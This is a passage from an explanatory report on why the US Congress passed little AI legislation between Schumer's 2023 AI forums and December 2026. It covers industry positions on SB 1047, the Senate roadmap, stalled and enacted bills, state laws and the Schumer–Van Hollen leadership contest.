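His position was a little narrower than those slogans suggest. At a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles that week, he said that lawmakers should regulate products rather than regulate AI like social media, according to *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under that approach, a health regulator could still block an unsafe AI diagnostic tool, for example, without any rule about how a company trains the model inside it. The approach would also suit Nvidia, which sells the chips that developers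 use for training and would lose business if a law slowed those developers down.

Huang's dealings with the Senate in 2026 concerned a different kind of rule, the export controls on sales of advanced chips to China. In June he declined Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify and offered a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead (Stan, 2026, *Huang declines Senate testimony on Nvidia China chip sales*). He appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, two days after House lawmakers questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

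Warren, who had objected to the first forum's format, thanked the chairman for holding this hearing "here in public." She said that, whatever people thought of AI regulation generally, she had not met an American, Democrat or Republican, who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's testimony is weak evidence about the show of hands because a company can accept export controls and oppose every new domestic rule on AI, or the other way round.

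### Broken promises or consistent positions

Schumer's question named no rule, so it was easy for the executives to raise their hands. Most of them had promised so little that it is hard to show they backed out once specific rules were proposed. Zuckerberg could oppose SB 1047 without contradicting anything he had said at the forum. Huang could say that existing law was enough and still believe that government had a role in applying it.

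OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits the skeptical reading best. Altman had asked for government to lead and for someone to evaluate models, but his company then opposed a bill that required evaluation, even after Wiener had weakened it. Altman welcomed a federal framework two years later, which softens the contradiction, because a company may reasonably prefer one national standard to a state's. But the phrase "consistent safety requirements" doesn't commit OpenAI to any particular duty or penalty, so it is still unclear whether the company would accept a strict federal law.

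Anthropic acted as a consistent critic of a bill might, saying what it wanted changed and moving toward support when the bill improved. Microsoft also proposed amendments, which is compatible with wanting a law, but it had earlier supported licensing, so its difficulties with a milder bill are somewhat surprising. The skeptical reading fits Musk's three-word endorsement of an essay in 2026 better than his support for a bill in 2024.

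Some people outside the companies, including Newsom and the computer scientist Andrew Ng, also supported regulation in general but opposed SB 1047. Ng preferred narrower measures, such as watermarks on AI-generated material and rules against deepfake pornography. Opposing the bill was therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith.

Schumer's question mentioned neither safety tests nor fines, and two polls on SB 1047 illustrate how much support can depend on such details. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, told Californians the bill would require safety tests and create liability for catastrophic harm, and about 70 percent supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and only 28 percent supported it.

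The gap between principle and policy remained in 2026. Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said in NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) that nearly all of Washington accepted the need for some policy on AI. "The real fight," she added, "is what governance looks like." Even Trump, in rejecting the executives' requests, boasted that his administration had restrained Anthropic, so he too could have endorsed the general principle that attendees raised their hands for at the first forum.

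## What Congress passed and did not pass

On the day of the first forum, Schumer told reporters that AI legislation could not take days or weeks, "but nor should it be years," and that he expected it "in the general category of months," according to NBC Bay Area. Maria Cantwell, whose Commerce Committee would handle many of the bills, thought Congress could finish within a year. Schumer said the European Union had gone too fast and would have to go back. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. As of early December 2026, nearly 39 months after the forum, Congress had passed no general law on AI.

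| Date | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The working group's roadmap | Non-binding |
| 2024 | Bills on elections, high-risk AI and personal data | Stalled |
| December 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act | Blocked by a few Republican senators |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act | Enacted |
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Blocked; the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it |
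| December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Issued, but cannot cancel a state law by itself |
| September 2026 | AI bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Stalled |
| September 2026 | AI safety bill under negotiation between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar | Stalled |

### The roadmap

The Senate AI Working Group published its roadmap on May 15, 2024, eight months after the first forum. The roadmap's most definite proposal was to reach "at least $32 billion per year" in funding for AI innovation outside defense as soon as possible. It also suggested emergency funding to fill the gap until then. Press accounts differed on the amount, and The Hill described "$32 billion in funding by 2026," which a reader could take for a single total.

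Schumer may have contributed to the confusion. Axios' *Second Capitol AI forum emphasizes need for funding* (2023) reports that he told reporters after the second forum that participants wanted "at a minimum $32 billion." Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Success* quotes him telling the Senate the next day that the spending "doesn't have to happen all at once," which makes an annual budget sound like a one-time sum.

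The group offered much less on regulation. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collected responses from outside experts, and those from civil society groups were almost all negative. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union complained that, on discrimination, the group had only acknowledged that "some have concerns." He wanted mandatory audits and a legal right for people to know when AI is used in decisions about them. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the document a roadmap for developing AI, but not "a meaningful roadmap to actually regulate AI."

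Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who led the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further and said the nine forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic." Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen agreed with the working group that privacy and safety protections are good for innovation, and said the question was whether Congress would now act.

Two forum participants who had spoken about the show of hands were also disappointed. Maya Wiley, who had asked in 2023 what "regulation" was supposed to mean, called the roadmap "a first small step" but said that its focus on industry overshadowed the harm AI could do. Suresh Venkatasubramanian had hoped that the unanimous answer would let later forums move on to the details, but he felt "disappointment and sadness" and noted that groups opposed to any AI governance were celebrating. IBM's Arvind Krishna praised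 the roadmap and said his company would help carry it out.

### The bills that failed in 2024

The 2024 election was the most pressing deadline. Schumer said that attendees at the first forum had discussed "the need to do something fairly immediate before the election," including about deepfakes. The week the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee considered three bills, none of which became law. They would have banned deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, required disclaimers on political ads made with AI, and given election officials guidance on the technology.

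Bills to set safeguards for high-risk AI systems and to protect personal data also failed despite bipartisan support, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves, passed the Senate by unanimous consent but stalled in the House.

Some narrower bills looked more promising for a while. In a summer speech that Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts To Advance Vital Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, Schumer praised the Commerce and Homeland Security committees for working on AI legislation. One of the bills, the Future of AI Innovation Act from Cantwell and the Republican Todd Young, would have given a legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests AI models. Another, from John Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, covered audits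 of AI systems.

Supporters hoped to attach several of these measures to bills that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024) reports that a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, refused to agree. Cruz saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. In committee, he had tried to replace the Future of AI Innovation Act with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything like it, but no other senator supported him. Young said nobody had ever made "a substantive objection" to the act.

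That December, Schumer said that he and House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, had agreed to finish AI legislation before the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the election. He said his talks with Johnson were continuing.

### One law, and a fight over the states

Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sponsored the Take It Down Act, the only AI-related bill on this list that Congress passed. President Donald Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It doesn't require AI developers to test their models or report accidents.

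Meanwhile, Republicans in the House had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. It would have preempted state laws even though Congress had no AI rules of its own to replace them. Senators first changed the measure so that states that regulated AI risked losing broadband funding. Then, on July 1, 2025, they voted 99–1 to remove it, with even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voting for removal. The vote was nearly unanimous, but like the show of hands, it required little agreement, because a senator could want states to stay free to regulate without wanting any particular federal rule.

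Trump tried again by executive order on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it directed the Commerce Department to list the ones the department considered burdensome. States with such laws could also lose some of their broadband money. Because a president cannot repeal a state law by order, Trump asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt them.

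States were writing most of the binding rules for AI developers. Since January 2026, California's SB 53, which Scott Wiener wrote after the veto of SB 1047, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

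### Stalled bills in 2026

In September 2026, days after several AI executives asked for more oversight, Hawley and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The two senators had proposed licensing in 2023 and introduced a bill in 2025 to require federal testing of advanced AI models before release.

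Cruz and Klobuchar were trying to write a separate AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that their talks were at a standstill by late September. Cruz now chaired the Commerce Committee and could put a bill on its agenda, but he said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement." Both senators said the committee would not act before the November election, and Cruz said he was frustrated by the delay. The two had gotten the Take It Down Act passed the year before, so the subject matter was probably a bigger obstacle than any inability to work together.

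Democrats then won majorities in both chambers. In NBC News exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and 76 percent opposed a new data center in their community. The 56 percent figure combines AI with data centers, so it can't show how many voters were motivated by the safety of AI models and how many by their electricity bills.

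Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on subjects from copyright to shutdown mechanisms were still in committee in December.

### Schumer's contest with Van Hollen

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, challenged Schumer for the party leadership on November 12 and made AI a central part of his campaign. He said that "the Senate moves like a glacier" compared with the risks of AI. *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026) reports that he also wanted to change Senate procedure so that bills opposed by powerful companies could not stall indefinitely.

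Hickenlooper asked both candidates for their plans in a letter on November 19. "Every day the Senate fails to act moves us closer to these potential dangers," he wrote (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of AI systems and clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also proposed that senators consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves, and creating a select committee with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had suggested a select committee in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

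In a detailed reply, Van Hollen called for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a joint committee of both parties, Giella (2026) reported in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*. He also wanted to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical subjects. Schumer's spokesperson told Newsweek that Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were working on "comprehensive legislation." The spokesperson said Schumer had spent months preparing with incoming committee chairs to "hit the ground running" in January, but the statement did not specify any rule that the legislation would contain.

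Schumer won on December 1 by 38 votes to 12 in a secret ballot, according to two people familiar with the result cited in ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). The margin is weak evidence of which AI plan Democratic senators preferred. The two candidates agreed on most issues, and some senators cared more about getting a younger spokesperson or about their own chances of promotion, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

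On December 6, Schumer announced that he would retire when his term ends, so he will spend his last two years in the Senate as majority leader (Fox, *Chuck Schumer to Retire in 2028 After Nearly Five Decades in Congress*, 2026). The next day he described his agenda in an interview with the Associated Press (*Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading*, 2026). The first group of bills would include a ban on stock trading by officials, health insurance tax credits and a repeal of Trump's tariffs. Schumer put stricter AI guardrails in a second group of "medium-term" bills that needed more time in committee.

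That may still be consistent with his spokesperson's promise, because committees could start in January on a bill that reaches the floor much later. But he described the first group as "simple things that you can draft," which implies that Democrats still had no AI bill ready three years after the forums. His new timetable is also vaguer than the one he gave in 2023.

### Why so little passed

Schumer's explanation, that Republicans walked away, is largely right about the end of 2024. Axios separately identified Cruz and a few other Republicans as the obstacle to adding AI measures to must-pass bills. His explanation is less convincing for the 14 months between the first forum and the election, when he controlled the Senate's schedule. The forums and the roadmap took up eight of those months, leaving the committees less than six. AI Now's leaders suggested that he meant to stall. There is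 no good evidence of that, but the process used up much of the time he had allowed for legislation.

Hickok and Rotenberg also blame the closed meetings, arguing that secrecy left journalists and voters with little idea of what the AI bills would do or why they were urgent. Secrecy may have made it harder to build support for particular bills, but the public hearings that committees held before the first forum had not produced a law either. Despite the closed meetings, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026 in Pew Research Center surveys, and the Cruz-Klobuchar talks still stalled that September.

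Disagreement over what a law should contain explains more. Cruz said it was why the 2026 talks had stopped, and Congress passed the Take It Down Act when the parties agreed on a specific harm and remedy. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants an immediate pause on advanced AI development and data center construction, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations" that also foster innovation.

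There is more agreement on independent testing. Van Hollen and Hickenlooper both support it, and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill to have outside experts evaluate leading models (Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*, 2026). Independent assessment was also one of the few ideas with broad support at the first forum, which makes it a plausible starting point. But disagreement can't be the only reason bills fail, because the Future of AI Innovation Act failed despite support from both parties and the industry.

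That bill's failure also suggests that lobbying doesn't explain every outcome. So does the 99–1 vote against the moratorium, which lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had pressed for, according to a June 2025 Financial Times report. Companies can still find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, as Van Hollen's complaint about procedure implies. Lobbying may well have weakened or delayed stricter proposals, but none of these failures can be confidently attributed to it.

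White House opposition can't explain Congress's failures on AI legislation in 2023 and 2024, when Biden was president and had issued his own AI order. It has mattered far more under Trump, who signed the Take It Down Act but has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules on AI technology. The Republican Congress also declined to pass restrictions on it.

The Senate's rules made all these obstacles harder to overcome. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Schumer needed at least nine Republicans when he led a majority of 51 in 2024. With 56 seats from January 2027, he will need four. The threshold matters less when senators agree, as they did on the Take It Down Act. It did not cause the moratorium's defeat, because the moratorium was in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority.

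If Trump vetoes an AI bill in 2027, Democrats will need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. In the Senate that means 67 votes if every senator votes, including at least 11 Republicans. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, and that Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that Congress must pass. Democrats tried to use a must-pass bill in 2024, when Schumer was majority leader and the president was a Democrat, but a few Republican senators stopped them.
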